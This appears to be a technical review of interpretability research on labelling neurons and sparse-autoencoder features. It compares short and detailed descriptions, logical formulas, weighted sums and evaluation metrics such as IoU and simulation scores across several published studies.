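Huang and colleagues also tested a stronger claim, that the model uses the neuron to represent the concept in the neuron's description. They swapped activations between two inputs. Suppose a model correctly completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researchers run it again on the same words, but give the neuron the activation it has on "The year after 2000 is". If the model uses the neuron to represent the year, it should now answer 2001. If it still answers 2024, the test gives no evidence that the model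 uses the neuron this way in this task.

They built such tasks for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations. One task was to name capital cities, and another was to give the past tense of a verb. Because a concept may be spread over many neurons, they swapped whole groups of them. They compared choosing the group by the scores of GPT-4's descriptions, by how closely a neuron's activation followed the relevant words, and at random. Choosing by description worked better than choosing at random only for numbers, and even there it worked far worse than choosing by activation. They found no task in which swapping a single neuron had the predicted effect.

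The swapping test refutes a conclusion that a reader might easily draw from OpenAI's descriptions, for example that editing a neuron labelled "locations" would change the model's output about places. It does not refute the descriptions themselves, because OpenAI had said that they covered only what makes a neuron fire, not its effects. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction more generally in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They argue that observations support claims about which things occur together, but a claim about the effect of an edit needs an experiment that makes the edit. A longer description of the inputs would not supply that experiment.

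Huang and colleagues also did not compare short descriptions with long ones, so their error rates don't show that extra words would have helped. In some of their examples, extra words made the description less clear. A reader of "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" can't tell whether the neuron should also fire on question marks. "Periods" would be shorter and easier to test. More than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions contained the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could mean Italian food, pizza ingredients or both. The researchers suggest that a programming language might be a better medium for such claims. Their results are strong evidence against trusting untested labels but weaker evidence against short ones, since a twenty-word label full of "related to" would be no more trustworthy.

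### Descriptions that change with the dataset

A label can also fit every example only because the examples all come from one kind of text. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found this in BERT, an early language model. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, they were about events on a particular date, such as 15 September 1940. In novels, they described people taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each of the three sets suggests a clear short label, different from the other two.

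The researchers then looked for patterns more systematically, using about 625,000 sentences from four datasets. Two people independently examined sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each contained a neuron's top examples or random sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top examples and in only 14% of the random sets. But a neuron's pattern often differed between datasets, with an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. When the researchers replaced the neuron with a random weighted combination of all the neurons in the layer, both people found a pattern in 82% of the sets. A clear pattern among top examples is therefore poor evidence that the neuron has a special meaning.

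Bolukbasi and colleagues give three causes. The four datasets contain very different kinds of sentences. BERT also gives similar sentences similar activations, so a neuron's top-ranked sentences are likely to resemble each other whatever the neuron does. Finally, people differ in how readily they see patterns. One annotator found 23 patterns in 40 sets of sentences, while another found 40 patterns in 25 sets.

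Some of the neurons' behaviour did hold across datasets. The researchers checked whether individual words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. This happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single dataset, but for only 1.9% in all four, which is still more than would be expected if the patterns were entirely an illusion.

The result may not apply equally to every unit. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that promote one specific next word, and argues that such neurons are more likely to behave consistently. Its examples for each neuron came from at least two parts of a varied text collection, which makes a shared pattern more convincing. The paper concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum in only one kind of text.

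SAE features still need such checks. Ronge and colleagues repeated some of Anthropic's work on features using an open model, Llama 3.1. They found features and used them to influence the output, but some features activated in unexpected ways, and features on similar themes were hard to tell apart. They point out that Anthropic's researchers have called automatic labels hypotheses about what a feature represents. Readers can easily forget this when a page lists thousands of such labels.

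Repeating the test on more data of the same kind won't reveal this problem. Yan and colleagues propose giving each neuron a set of candidate labels instead of one, found by repeatedly sampling the test data. The set shows how much the choice of label depends on chance. But if the test data are all Quora questions, no sample would suggest historical events. Their example of a harmful label is a neuron in a chest X-ray model that is said to represent cloudy areas in the lungs but actually responds to a hospital's markings on the image. If every test image of cloudy lungs has such markings, resampling can't separate the two, but images from another hospital could.

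### Stated and hidden omissions

Every short description omits something, and readers who don't know this can be misled. For example, they might take "the word stop" as a complete account of the invented unit. "The word stop (precision 0.1, recall 1.0)" is almost as short, but it shows that nine out of ten occurrences of "stop" will not make the unit fire. Adding these two numbers largely answers the complaint about unearned confidence.

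The numbers depend on the threshold and the text, so a label for neuron 221 would also have to name the dataset. They measure how much a description leaves out without identifying what is missing. From a recall of 0.5 for "snow and skiing", a reader could infer that something else activates the neuron, but not that it is dogs.

Finding hidden omissions takes more work. Kim and colleagues built a visual tool, *DECODE*, in which three explainers independently describe each SAE feature and each description receives three scores. A person then compares the descriptions with the examples. The tool has two categories for omissions: "Missed Syntax", when the descriptions omit something like a shared prefix, and "Missed Context", when they omit a shared topic or tone. Disagreement between the explainers is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence because, as the researchers acknowledge,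 explainers can share the same biases. Three explainers that see the same top examples will also all miss whatever those examples leave out.

How much a label can leave out depends on how the reader uses it. A researcher browsing for units about winter sports loses little from an incomplete label, since they will look at examples before relying on it. Someone who needs every unit that responds to dogs has a bigger problem, because a search of the labels will miss neuron 136, whose label doesn't mention them.

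Errors in a short description matter more when the unit is used for monitoring. Tian and colleagues point out that if a feature seems to represent harmful requests, its activating examples can't be used to tell which harmful requests fail to activate it. Suppose an alarm goes off whenever such a unit fires, and the unit's label is as accurate as the average in Huang and colleagues' test. The alarm would miss 36% of the requests that fit the label, and half of the times it went off would be for something else. Weak activations also matter to someone who plans to switch a unit off. For example, removing neuron 136 to make a network worse at recognising snow could also affect its answers about dogs.

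A label cannot show that a unit never responds to something, because a single omission from the label could make that claim false. If a label does not mention dogs, the explainer may only have seen no dogs. Researchers can check by testing the unit on dogs directly. If it does not fire on any of 3,000 varied pictures of dogs, they can be about 95% confident that it fires on fewer than 1 in 1,000 such pictures, though this does not prove that it never fires on them.

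## What each added concept gains in formulas and weighted sums

A researcher can measure how much a label leaves out by adding concepts to the description one at a time and scoring each version. Logical formulas and weighted sums suit this experiment because a program picks each added concept by a fixed rule, whereas a language model given ten more words may use them for padding.

### How the search builds a formula

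Mu and Andreas described the 512 neurons in a late layer of ResNet-18, an image network trained to recognise scenes. Thresholding turns each neuron into a map of the pixels on which it fires. Human annotators had already marked the pixels that show each of the 1,105 concepts, so the search only has to compare maps:

1. Score every single concept by its IoU with the neuron's map, and keep the ten best. This set is called the beam.
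2. Extend each formula in the beam by one concept, using AND, OR or AND NOT, and score the results.
3. Keep the ten best formulas, and repeat step 2 until they reach the maximum length, N.

With N = 1, this is the same as Network Dissection, an earlier method that gives each neuron its best single concept.

Longer formulas take longer to find. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) report that the search scores about 40,000 formulas per neuron to reach a length of three. They cut this to 129 by calculating the highest IoU each formula could have, based on the sizes and rough outlines of its concepts, and skipping those that could not score highest. This reduced the time per neuron from over an hour to under two minutes, and the search still finds the best formula within the beam.

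The search adds one concept at a time to the end of a formula, so it cannot build some rules at any length, such as "(cat AND white) OR (dog AND black)". It can also add redundant concepts. The ten-concept formula for neuron 26 includes "aqueduct" and "viaduct" twice each, joined by OR each time, so eight concepts would give the same result.

### The first few concepts gain the most

The mean IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten, an increase of 68%, and rose little after that. Neuron 106 was among the neurons that improved most. Its best single concept is "bullring". With ten concepts, its formula lists seven other kinds of sports ground and excludes football fields and railings, so the neuron seems to detect sports fields in general.

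The paper's appendix lists neurons in numerical order, without selecting for good examples, so readers can see where the gains come from. The last row of the table averages 28 of those neurons.

| Neuron | Best single concept | IoU, length 1 | IoU, up to 3 | IoU, up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 106 (sports fields) | bullring | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| 3 (screens) | auditorium | 0.094 | 0.177 | 0.230 |
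| 16 (gyms, windmills, others) | indoor skating rink | 0.031 | 0.064 | 0.112 |
| 29 (house fronts) | house | 0.088 | 0.092 | 0.093 |
| Average of 28 neurons | | 0.059 | 0.088 | 0.102 |

On average, the second and third concepts add 0.014 each, and the next seven add 0.002 each. For seven of the 28 neurons, including neuron 29, going from three concepts to ten gains less than 0.005 in total. Neuron 29's long formula excludes plants, alleys, stairs and three other things, which together add only 0.001.

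Neuron 16 is an exception because the last seven concepts gain more than the second and third did. Its three-concept formula covers only indoor sports, while the longer one adds windmills, aircraft hangars and fire escapes. Mu and Andreas judged this neuron to be polysemantic, which a limit of three concepts would have hidden.

The language network needed longer formulas. It classifies whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The concepts were the 2,000 most common words and the parts of speech, each in either the first or the second sentence, plus four levels of word overlap between the two. Scores were still rising past a formula length of 30, perhaps because each word appears in so few sentence pairs.

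### Why IoU stays low and still keeps rising

If a formula's precision and recall are equal, an IoU of 0.099 means both are 0.18. So even with ten concepts, the typical formula misses most of the area where the neuron fires, and the neuron doesn't fire on most of the area that fits the formula. Mu and Andreas suggest that the rest could be noise, mistakes by the neuron, or concepts missing from their list.

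Part of the shortfall arises because IoU is measured in pixels. Each neuron fires on 0.5% of pixels, so a formula that matches 5% of pixels cannot have an IoU above 0.1, even if it matches every pixel where the neuron fires. Scene concepts such as "auditorium" apply to the whole picture. If a neuron fired on a tenth of the area of every auditorium picture and nowhere else, the label "auditorium" would get an IoU of only 0.1, even though the neuron would detect auditoriums perfectly.

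A low IoU also makes it easy for an extra concept to improve the score. Suppose a formula has an IoU of J, and someone adds "OR B". Let q be the share of the newly covered pixels on which the neuron fires. The added firings increase the intersection, and the added false matches increase the union, so IoU rises whenever

q > J / (1 + J)

Excluding an area with AND NOT raises IoU if the neuron fires on less than this share of it. For an added area to raise IoU, the neuron has to fire on more than 5.6% of its pixels when J is 0.059, and on more than a third when J is 0.5.

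This threshold is always below the formula's current precision, so adding a concept can raise IoU while lowering precision. For example, suppose a formula covers 1,000 pixels, and the unit fires on 100 of them and on another 100 elsewhere. The formula's precision is 0.100 and its IoU is 0.0909. Adding a concept that covers 100 new pixels, 9 of which the unit fires on, raises IoU to 0.0915 and lowers precision to 0.099.

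The same pattern appears in real networks. Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, criticise IoU for favouring longer formulas "by design". They propose detection accuracy, which is the share, among pictures containing the described thing, in which the neuron fires somewhere on it. This is precision, counted by picture instead of by pixel. In ResNet-18, three-concept formulas had a higher IoU than single concepts for 99.8% of neurons, but a higher detection accuracy for only 43%. As formulas grew from one concept to ten, IoU generally rose while detection accuracy generally fell.

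They also tried stopping the search once detection accuracy no longer improved, which left 245 of the 512 neurons with one concept. On inspection, they judged that for 179 of these, the single concept summed up the concepts in the longer formula. For the other 66, the longer formulas had simply failed to raise the score.

Detection accuracy ignores recall, however, so a neuron that fires on every bullring and on many other sports fields would get a perfect score for "bullring". Researchers can therefore use the score to spot an added concept that matches poorly, but not to confirm that a short formula is complete. When Makinwa and colleagues used it both to choose the formula and to stop the search, the formulas for 438 of the 512 neurons contained a single concept.

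### Telling neurons apart

A longer formula can also distinguish neurons that share a single-concept label. With one concept each, the 512 image neurons had only about 196 different labels. Fifteen neurons were labeled "pool table" and twelve "house". The table shows the share of formulas that belong to just one neuron.

| Maximum length | Image network | Language network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 39% |
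| 3 | 97% | 86% |
| 5 | 99% | 96% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |

Mu and Andreas see this as evidence that neurons are much more specialised than single labels suggest. The evidence is weak, because there are 224 million ways to choose three concepts from 1,105, and tiny differences between two similar neurons are enough to give them different formulas. At length three, for example, the image network has neurons labelled "sink OR toilet OR bathtub" and others labelled "sink OR toilet OR countertop", but both groups respond to bathroom fittings. For someone searching a list of labels, going from one concept to three removes most duplicates, and going from three to ten adds almost nothing.

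### Accurate formulas that reveal shortcuts

Mu and Andreas also asked whether the neurons that formulas describe well are the ones that help the network. For each neuron, they measured how often the network is right on inputs that make the neuron fire. In the image network, this accuracy tended to be higher for neurons with a higher IoU. The correlation was 0.31 with formulas of up to ten concepts, and it grew as formulas got longer.

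In the language network, the correlation was −0.60 with formulas of up to three concepts, and it was most clearly negative when formulas were short. Whether one sentence follows from another depends on the meaning of both, so a neuron that matches a simple rule about words is probably responding to a shortcut. One such neuron fires when the second sentence contains "nobody". Its formula, which also includes three exclusions, has an IoU of 0.465.

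To test this, Mu and Andreas took a pair of sentences, the first describing three women preparing a meal and the second saying "the ladies are cooking", and changed the second to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking". The new sentence neither follows from the first nor contradicts it, but the network answered "contradiction". A short, accurate formula was useful here because it exposed a fault in the network.

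A formula can have a high IoU without being informative. Another neuron's formula, with an IoU of 0.586, requires a noun in the first sentence and the absence of "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody" from the second. Almost any sentence pair fits it. A formula that fits every input has an IoU equal to the share of inputs on which the neuron fires, so this score probably reflects how often the neuron fires. Mu and Andreas classed the neuron's function as unclear.

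An extra concept can be useful because it suggests an experiment, even if it adds little to the score. One image neuron, described as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", helps the network recognise swimming holes. When the researchers coloured the water in a picture blue, the network's answer changed from "swimming hole" to "grotto", and the same happened in several other networks. The description "water OR river" would not have suggested changing the colour.

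### Weighted sums with a stopping rule

When formulas have a fixed maximum length, the same limit applies to simple and complicated neurons. Oikarinen and Weng's method, Linear Explanations, uses weighted sums whose length varies by neuron. One version takes the concept probabilities from human labels, and the other takes them from SigLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text.

The search begins with a weight for every concept, chosen to minimise

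squared prediction error + λ × (0.99 × Σ|w| + 0.005 × Σw²)

The penalty, with strength λ, pushes most weights to zero, and a greedy search then builds the final description. At each step, the search takes the ten available concepts with the highest weights, refits a small model with each added in turn, and measures the correlation between predicted and real activations on held-out pictures. It adds the best concept if the correlation rises by at least a set tolerance (0.02 in the experiments) and permanently discards any candidate that falls short. It stops at ten concepts or when no candidate meets the tolerance.

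Take an invented neuron whose best concept at each step is as follows.

| Concept added | Correlation | Gain | Added at a tolerance of 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|
| boat | 0.250 | 0.250 | yes |
| bridge | 0.310 | 0.060 | yes |
| seagull | 0.335 | 0.025 | yes |
| rope | 0.348 | 0.013 | no, so the search stops |
| crane | 0.359 | 0.011 | not reached |

The description is a weighted sum of boat, bridge and seagull. A tolerance of 0.05 would have stopped the search after "bridge", and a tolerance of 0.01 would have included all five concepts. The rule tests each added concept separately. Adding both rope and crane would gain 0.024, but neither gains enough alone to meet the tolerance, so the search leaves out both.

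The next table gives the average number of concepts chosen for real neurons, with the correlation on test images in brackets. For comparison, it includes CLIP-Dissect, which gives each neuron a single label based on its strongest activations.

| Network | Human labels | SigLIP | CLIP-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 4.37 (0.29) | 4.68 (0.38) | 1 (0.19) |
| ResNet-18 | 4.70 (0.34) | 4.25 (0.44) | 1 (0.22) |
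| VGG-16 | 7.60 (0.43) | 6.08 (0.50) | 1 (0.23) |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.97 (0.32) | 1.82 (0.35) | 1 (0.17) |
| ViT-L/32 | 1.53 (0.19) | 1.51 (0.22) | 1 (0.05) |

The weighted sums score at least about twice as high as single labels, but the extra concepts don't account for all of the gain. In ViT-B/16, the score doubles with an average of fewer than one extra concept per neuron. Much of that improvement probably comes from choosing concepts that fit the whole range of activations instead of only the highest ones.

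A short sum also doesn't prove that a neuron is simple. Oikarinen and Weng think that most neurons in the two ViT networks either have one clear meaning or aren't described well by any concept on the list. The search stops early for both kinds, and only the score distinguishes them.

Even the higher-scoring explanations leave most of a neuron's behaviour unexplained, since a correlation of 0.38 accounts for about 14% of the variation in activation. In a stricter test, the researchers replaced the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measured how much the network's loss changed. On a scale where always predicting the average scores 0 and perfect predictions score 1, the SigLIP version scored 0.07 for ResNet-50.

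### Separate formulas for separate activation ranges

La Rosa and colleagues use additional concepts to describe the weaker activations. They divide each neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges with a standard clustering method and find a three-concept formula for each range. This is the 15-concept method that Oikarinen and Weng criticised. The table gives the averages for ResNet-18. Default formulas are those the search also returns for untrained networks, such as "black OR blue OR grey".

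| Activations described | IoU | Precision | Recall | Neurons with a default formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.5%, one concept | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.14 | |
| Top 0.5%, three concepts | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.15 | |
| Range 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0% |
| Range 4 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0% |
| Range 3 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 1% |
| Range 2 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 37% |
| Range 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 93% |

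The average IoU over the five ranges is 0.15, almost twice the 0.08 for one formula, but the researchers point out that the two lowest ranges raise the average. The formulas for those ranges have the highest IoU but are the least informative. The ranges cover a large share of pixels, so a broad label scores well on them even if the neuron isn't responding to anything in particular. For example, if a neuron fired at random on a third of all pixels, a label that fits every pixel would get an IoU of a third.

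Going by the last column, about four of the 15 concepts in a typical description belong to default formulas, and a reader could skip them. The other eleven can be informative. For example, one neuron responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different activation ranges. Another responds to streets in every range, but in more specific settings as activation rises. The researchers inspected 128 neurons and judged about 85% to be polysemantic over the full range, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas had found among the strongest activations. The researchers warn that such judgements are subjective.

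Adding more than five ranges brought little. The search mostly returned the same formulas again, with lower average scores.

### Changing the vocabulary instead of the length

Human annotators have marked only a few image collections in this detail. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) replaces the annotators with a segmentation model, which can mark the pixels that show any concept a user names. It keeps the five ranges and the limit of three concepts per formula, and uses a beam of five. On scene images that also have human annotations, the scores were similar. In the highest range, the IoU was 0.079 with the model's annotations and 0.070 with the human ones.

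The user can also set the level of detail by grouping concepts. For a network that recognises bird species, one group held species, colours and shapes, and another held parts of birds. For one neuron, the highest-scoring formula could use concepts from every group, but the formulas limited to a single group showed that the neuron responds to both particular species and particular parts. A formula limited to three concepts can leave out one that matches the neuron because others match it better. Writing a separate formula for each level of detail recovers some of these concepts without making any formula longer.

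A vocabulary that is too general makes formulas broad. In the bird network's highest range, a segmentation model limited to a fixed list of everyday concepts produced labels such as "bird" and "animal". These labels had a recall of 0.67 and a precision of 0.03, while formulas from the tailored vocabulary had 0.19 and 0.13. In a study with 100 people, participants on average rated the general labels higher for matching the highlighted areas (3.8 against 3.3 out of 5) but much lower for relevance to recognising species (2.6 against 4.3). Someone who checks only whether a label fits the examples could therefore easily prefer "bird".

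The choice of vocabulary also affects how stable a description is. Formulas from human annotations and formulas from model annotations of the same scene pictures shared 82% of their concepts in the middle range but only 56% in the highest. Some disagreements were between close alternatives such as "CD player" and "video player", and adding a fourth concept would not settle which name is right.

### How much of the gain would survive on new pictures

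Raising the limit on the number of concepts cannot lower the best formula's score on the data used for the search, as long as the search keeps the best formula it has found. This is because every formula of up to three concepts is also a formula of up to ten. The size of any gain is not guaranteed, and chance can contribute to it.

Rare concepts are the most likely to be added by chance. Makinwa and colleagues, for example, kept any concept that appeared in at least five pictures. Suppose 300 rare concepts are unrelated to a neuron, and each has a 1 in 50 chance of passing the threshold for raising IoU on the search pictures. About six would pass by luck, almost enough to fill the seven places between a three-concept formula and a ten-concept one. Each would raise IoU only slightly because it covers so few pixels, so gains of 0.002 per concept are about what we would expect. "Badminton court"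 is plainly a sensible addition for neuron 106, so the observed gains aren't necessarily accidents, but we can't tell sensible additions from lucky ones by their scores alone.

Separating them would require searching on some pictures and scoring on others. Mu and Andreas report IoU on the same data they searched, and so do the later studies of formulas. Some of these data come from "validation" sets, but only in the sense that the network did not train on them. La Rosa and colleagues' runs on untrained networks are a partial check, because they show which formulas the search produces when the network has learned nothing. Comparing trained and untrained networks at every formula length would show how much of the rise in IoU comes from the search.

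Oikarinen and Weng fit the weights on 70% of the pictures, use 10% to decide when to stop, and report scores on the remaining 20%, which is 10,000 pictures for ResNet-50. They also tried replacing the greedy search with a fixed number of concepts, chosen by largest weight. Going from four concepts to five raised the test correlation from 0.296 to 0.314 with human labels and from 0.355 to 0.377 with SigLIP. The fifth concept therefore improved predictions on new pictures by about as much as the tolerance of 0.02 would require.

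With SigLIP, changing the list of concepts from the 1,000 ImageNet class names to a set of 8,438 concepts raised the test correlation from 0.338 to 0.377, nearly twice the gain from adding a fifth concept. A list of the 20,000 most common English words did worse, at 0.356, perhaps because it lacked some of the precise class names.

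## Comparisons of short and detailed text descriptions

Unlike a program that builds a formula, a language model writing a text description has no fixed rule for adding each concept, so researchers usually control the length with a line in the prompt.

### Word limits in prompts

Limits on description length vary widely. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) asks for one to three words to label units of image networks, and *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) asks for one to eight. Delisle and Tan use one-sentence descriptions, and Zhang and Wang set limits of 15, 30 and 60 words. Other prompts ask for a short or concise description without a numerical limit.

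This variation comes partly from how the researchers use the labels. LINE inserts each label into a request for "a realistic photo of" it, so each label has to be a short noun phrase. O'Neill and colleagues' labels appear next to sliders that people use to steer a search for scientific papers, where there is little room for a sentence.

A word limit can force an explainer to choose between a description that is too broad and one that is too narrow. For example, "stop after don't or can't" has five words, so it fits a limit of eight but not a limit of three. With three words, an explainer would probably write either "the word stop", which includes "stop" in other contexts, or "don't stop", which leaves out "can't stop".

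### The "Occam's razor" instruction

O'Neill and colleagues report that an instruction to prefer simplicity improved their labels. They trained SAEs on embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) of the abstracts of about 272,000 astrophysics papers and 153,000 machine learning papers. Each SAE feature had one activation per abstract.

To label a feature, GPT-4o read the five abstracts that activated it most, along with random abstracts that did not activate it. The prompt then gave these steps:

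1. List the topics that the activating abstracts share, at several levels of generality.
2. Rule out any topic that also appears in the non-activating abstracts.
3. Decide which topic, at which level of generality, probably activates the feature. Use Occam's razor (the principle of preferring the simplest explanation), "as long as it fits the provided evidence".
4. Summarise the answer in one to eight words.

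A cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, used the label to predict whether the feature fires on six abstracts, three on which it does and three random ones on which it does not. Each prediction was a number from −1 (the feature certainly does not fire) to +1 (it certainly fires). The score was the correlation between these predictions and the feature's actual firing. The median score was 0.65 to 0.71 for machine learning, depending on the SAE, and 0.85 to 0.98 for astrophysics.

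O'Neill and colleagues write that performance "significantly increased" when they included the Occam's razor instruction, but they give no figures and don't report whether the labels became shorter or more general. If the eight-word limit applied with and without the instruction, the labels had little room to get shorter, so a change in generality or in the choice of topic seems more likely.

More general labels would probably have scored better on this test even if they were less accurate. Suppose a feature fires on 1% of papers, and a broad label fits 5% of papers, including all of those. The label's precision is only 0.2, but it fits just 4% of the papers on which the feature is silent. It therefore has an 88% chance of fitting none of the three random ones and making no mistake on the test. A narrow label with perfect precision that fits only half of the papers on which the feature fires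 has a 12.5% chance of fitting all three abstracts on which the feature fires.

The improvement could also be real, because a preference for simple answers may have kept accidental details of the five abstracts out of the labels. Distinguishing the two possibilities would require repeating the comparison with near misses as the non-firing abstracts and counting the words in both sets of labels.

Two other results from the same study affect comparisons of description length. First, scores were higher for SAEs with fewer features. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that these SAEs learn coarser features, which are easier to identify. An eight-word description may therefore be detailed enough for features from some SAEs but not others. Second, on a sample of 50 features, labels written by GPT-4o scored about the same as those written by the weaker GPT-3.5 when GPT-3.5 made the predictions. A weak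 scorer can hide differences between descriptions, including differences due to length.

### Shorter evidence for the explainer

Lee and colleagues' comparison also involves length, but of the prompts the explainer reads rather than the descriptions it writes. They presented the same excerpts in five formats and had a language model describe GPT-2 XL neurons from each. They calculated simulation scores, and five members of the team also rated the descriptions from 1 to 5 without knowing which format had produced them. Each rated one neuron from each of the 48 layers, which gave 240 evaluations per explainer.

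| Format of the excerpts | Tokens in the prompt | Simulation score, GPT-3.5 | Rating, GPT-3.5 | Chosen as best, GPT-3.5 | Rating, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every token with its activation (OpenAI's format) | 2,338 | 0.172 | 3.49 | 14% | 4.37 |
| Plain text, then a list of strongly activating tokens | 959 | 0.212 | 4.31 | 33% | 4.40 |
| Text with those tokens in brackets | 886 | 0.189 | 4.05 | 18% | 4.27 |
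| Brackets and list | 1,032 | 0.207 | 4.20 | 20% | 4.35 |
| Brackets, list and activation values | 1,360 | 0.197 | 3.84 | 15% | 4.31 |

With GPT-3.5, the format with plain text and a list had the best simulation score and the best ratings. With GPT-4, the ratings were too close to separate the formats. The last format presents roughly the same information as OpenAI's more compactly and did better than OpenAI's with GPT-3.5, so the layout of the evidence matters as well as the amount.

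Lee and colleagues report the lengths of the prompts but not of the descriptions, so we can't tell from the table whether people prefer short descriptions. An example from their rating form shows how length and content can vary separately. It gives five descriptions of a neuron that responds to words about shops. The shortest, "words related to retail and stores", has six words. The longest has thirteen and adds three examples, "retail", "retailers" and "shops". Another is just as short as the first but replaces "stores" with "products", which arguably changes the claim more than the seven extra words do.

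They also used an automatic measure to score how similar in meaning GPT-3.5's descriptions were to the ones OpenAI had published. The average similarity rose from 0.847 with OpenAI's format to 0.880 with the plain text and list. This is an easy way to compare prompts, but it would be a poor way to compare descriptions of different lengths, because a description more detailed than the published one could score lower even if the added detail is correct.

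### Specific and general labels of the same length

LINE gives each unit of an image network several specific labels and one more general summary, all with a limit of three words. Comparing them therefore shows the effect of generality when length hardly changes. The method works as follows:

1. Start with ten labels, five of which already match the unit well, and score each one.
2. Have a language model propose a new label based on the scores so far.
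3. Have an image generator make five pictures of it, and use the unit's average activation on them as the label's score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times.
5. Have the language model read the three best labels and propose a summary of what they share, then score it in the same way.
6. Return the label with the highest score.

One unit in a network trained to recognise scenes had "weightlifting" as its best label, with an average activation of 1.46. Its other high-scoring labels included "pool table", so the summary was "table-based exercise", which had an average activation of 0.66. The next table shows four units from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

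| Best label | Activation | Second-best label | Activation | Summary | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ptarmigan (a kind of grouse) | 2.91 | bird | 2.80 | bird | 2.80 |
| peacock | 3.32 | bottlecap | 3.03 | iridescence | 0.88 |
| French horn | 2.66 | safety pin | 2.57 | curved shape | 0.28 |
| Bouvier des Flandres (a dog breed) | 2.25 | organ | 2.16 | dog breed | 0.17 |

Zaigrajew and colleagues show twelve randomly selected units from this network. The best labels activate the units at 2.99 on average, and the summaries at 1.72. For five of the twelve, the summary activates the unit less than a third as strongly as the best label does.

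This doesn't mean that the specific labels are more accurate. If the summary scored highest, it would become the best label, so the best label can never score lower than the summary. When the search ran for twenty rounds instead of ten, the summary scored highest for about 4% of units.

The score itself also favours specific labels. The average activation on pictures of birds is a weighted average over the different kinds of bird:

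average for "bird" = Σ (share of pictures showing kind i) × (average for kind i)

The score for "bird" is a weighted average of the scores for each kind of bird, so at least one kind must score at least as high, apart from chance variation from using only five pictures. If a unit responded equally to all birds, "ptarmigan" would score the same as "bird" even though it would describe very few of the unit's firings. Like precision, the score depends only on pictures that fit the label, so it doesn't measure recall.

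The size of the gap is more informative. "Bird" activates the first unit almost as strongly as "ptarmigan" and covers far more, so it is probably the better description. In the other three rows, the two best labels have little in common. A unit that responds to a dog breed and to organs has no natural three-word summary, and "dog breed" leaves out the organs and is too broad for a single breed. Describing this unit accurately probably takes two concepts joined by "or", which a three-word limit makes difficult.

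### One label or three

Zaigrajew and colleagues also tested longer descriptions by joining each unit's three best labels with "AND". This comes closer to isolating the effect of length, because it changes the number of labels but not the search or the unit. They ran the same comparison with INVERT, an earlier method that builds descriptions from a fixed list of concepts.

The table gives three measures, averaged over six networks with 100 units from each. The first is the chance that a picture generated from the description activates the unit more strongly than a random photograph does. The second is the difference between the unit's average activation on the generated pictures and on random photographs, in standard deviations of its activation on the photographs. The third is the correlation, over real photographs, between the unit's activation and SigLIP's score for how well the photograph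 matches the description.

| Method | Chance of beating a random photo, one label | Three labels | Gap in standard deviations, one label | Three labels | Correlation, one label | Three labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 0.96 | 3.71 | 3.86 | 0.047 | 0.072 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 0.88 | 1.81 | 2.25 | 0.024 | 0.051 |

For LINE, the first measure was already near its maximum, and the second rose by only 4%, compared with 24% for INVERT. The correlation doubled for INVERT and rose by half for LINE, with an increase in each of the six LINE networks. This agrees with the results for weighted sums, where the first few extra concepts also improved predictions across the full range of activations. All of these correlations are very low, though, so even the longer descriptions predict little of the activation.

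The longer descriptions may also suit SigLIP better than they suit people. Someone who takes "French horn AND safety pin AND curved shape" literally will look for pictures that contain all three and find almost none, but SigLIP can give a high match score to a picture that contains only one. Zaigrajew and colleagues kept the single label as their main output because the combined labels can be too complicated or consist of synonyms. A description made of three synonyms counts as three concepts but makes almost the same claim as a single label.

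### When a model judges which description is better

A researcher can also ask a language model which of two descriptions is better. This is convenient, but the model may have a length bias, meaning it tends to choose the longer description for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues found that people can have a similar bias toward long explanations.

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) used a judge of this kind to compare neuron descriptions for Llama 3.1. Its method, ROTATE, splits a neuron's weights, the fixed numbers that determine what it responds to, into parts that each relate to a small group of words. A language model describes each part, and another model merges the descriptions of up to 50 parts into a description of the neuron.

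They compared the results with two other sets of descriptions. A language model wrote concise descriptions for the first set, using the 20 texts that most strongly activated each neuron and the words most closely related to its weights. Transluce, an AI research group, published the second set in 2024. Its method generates several candidate descriptions from the most strongly activating texts and scores them with a simulator.

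Gemini 3 Flash judged which of two descriptions better explained a neuron's firing on a single text. It judged every pair twice, with the order of the descriptions swapped, and disagreeing answers counted as a tie. The comparison covered 150 random neurons from three layers.

ROTATE's descriptions beat Transluce's by the widest margin on texts ranked between 100th and 500th by activation, winning 63% to 69% of comparisons. They nearly tied with the concise descriptions on the top 100 texts but did clearly better on texts with weaker activations and on texts from another collection.

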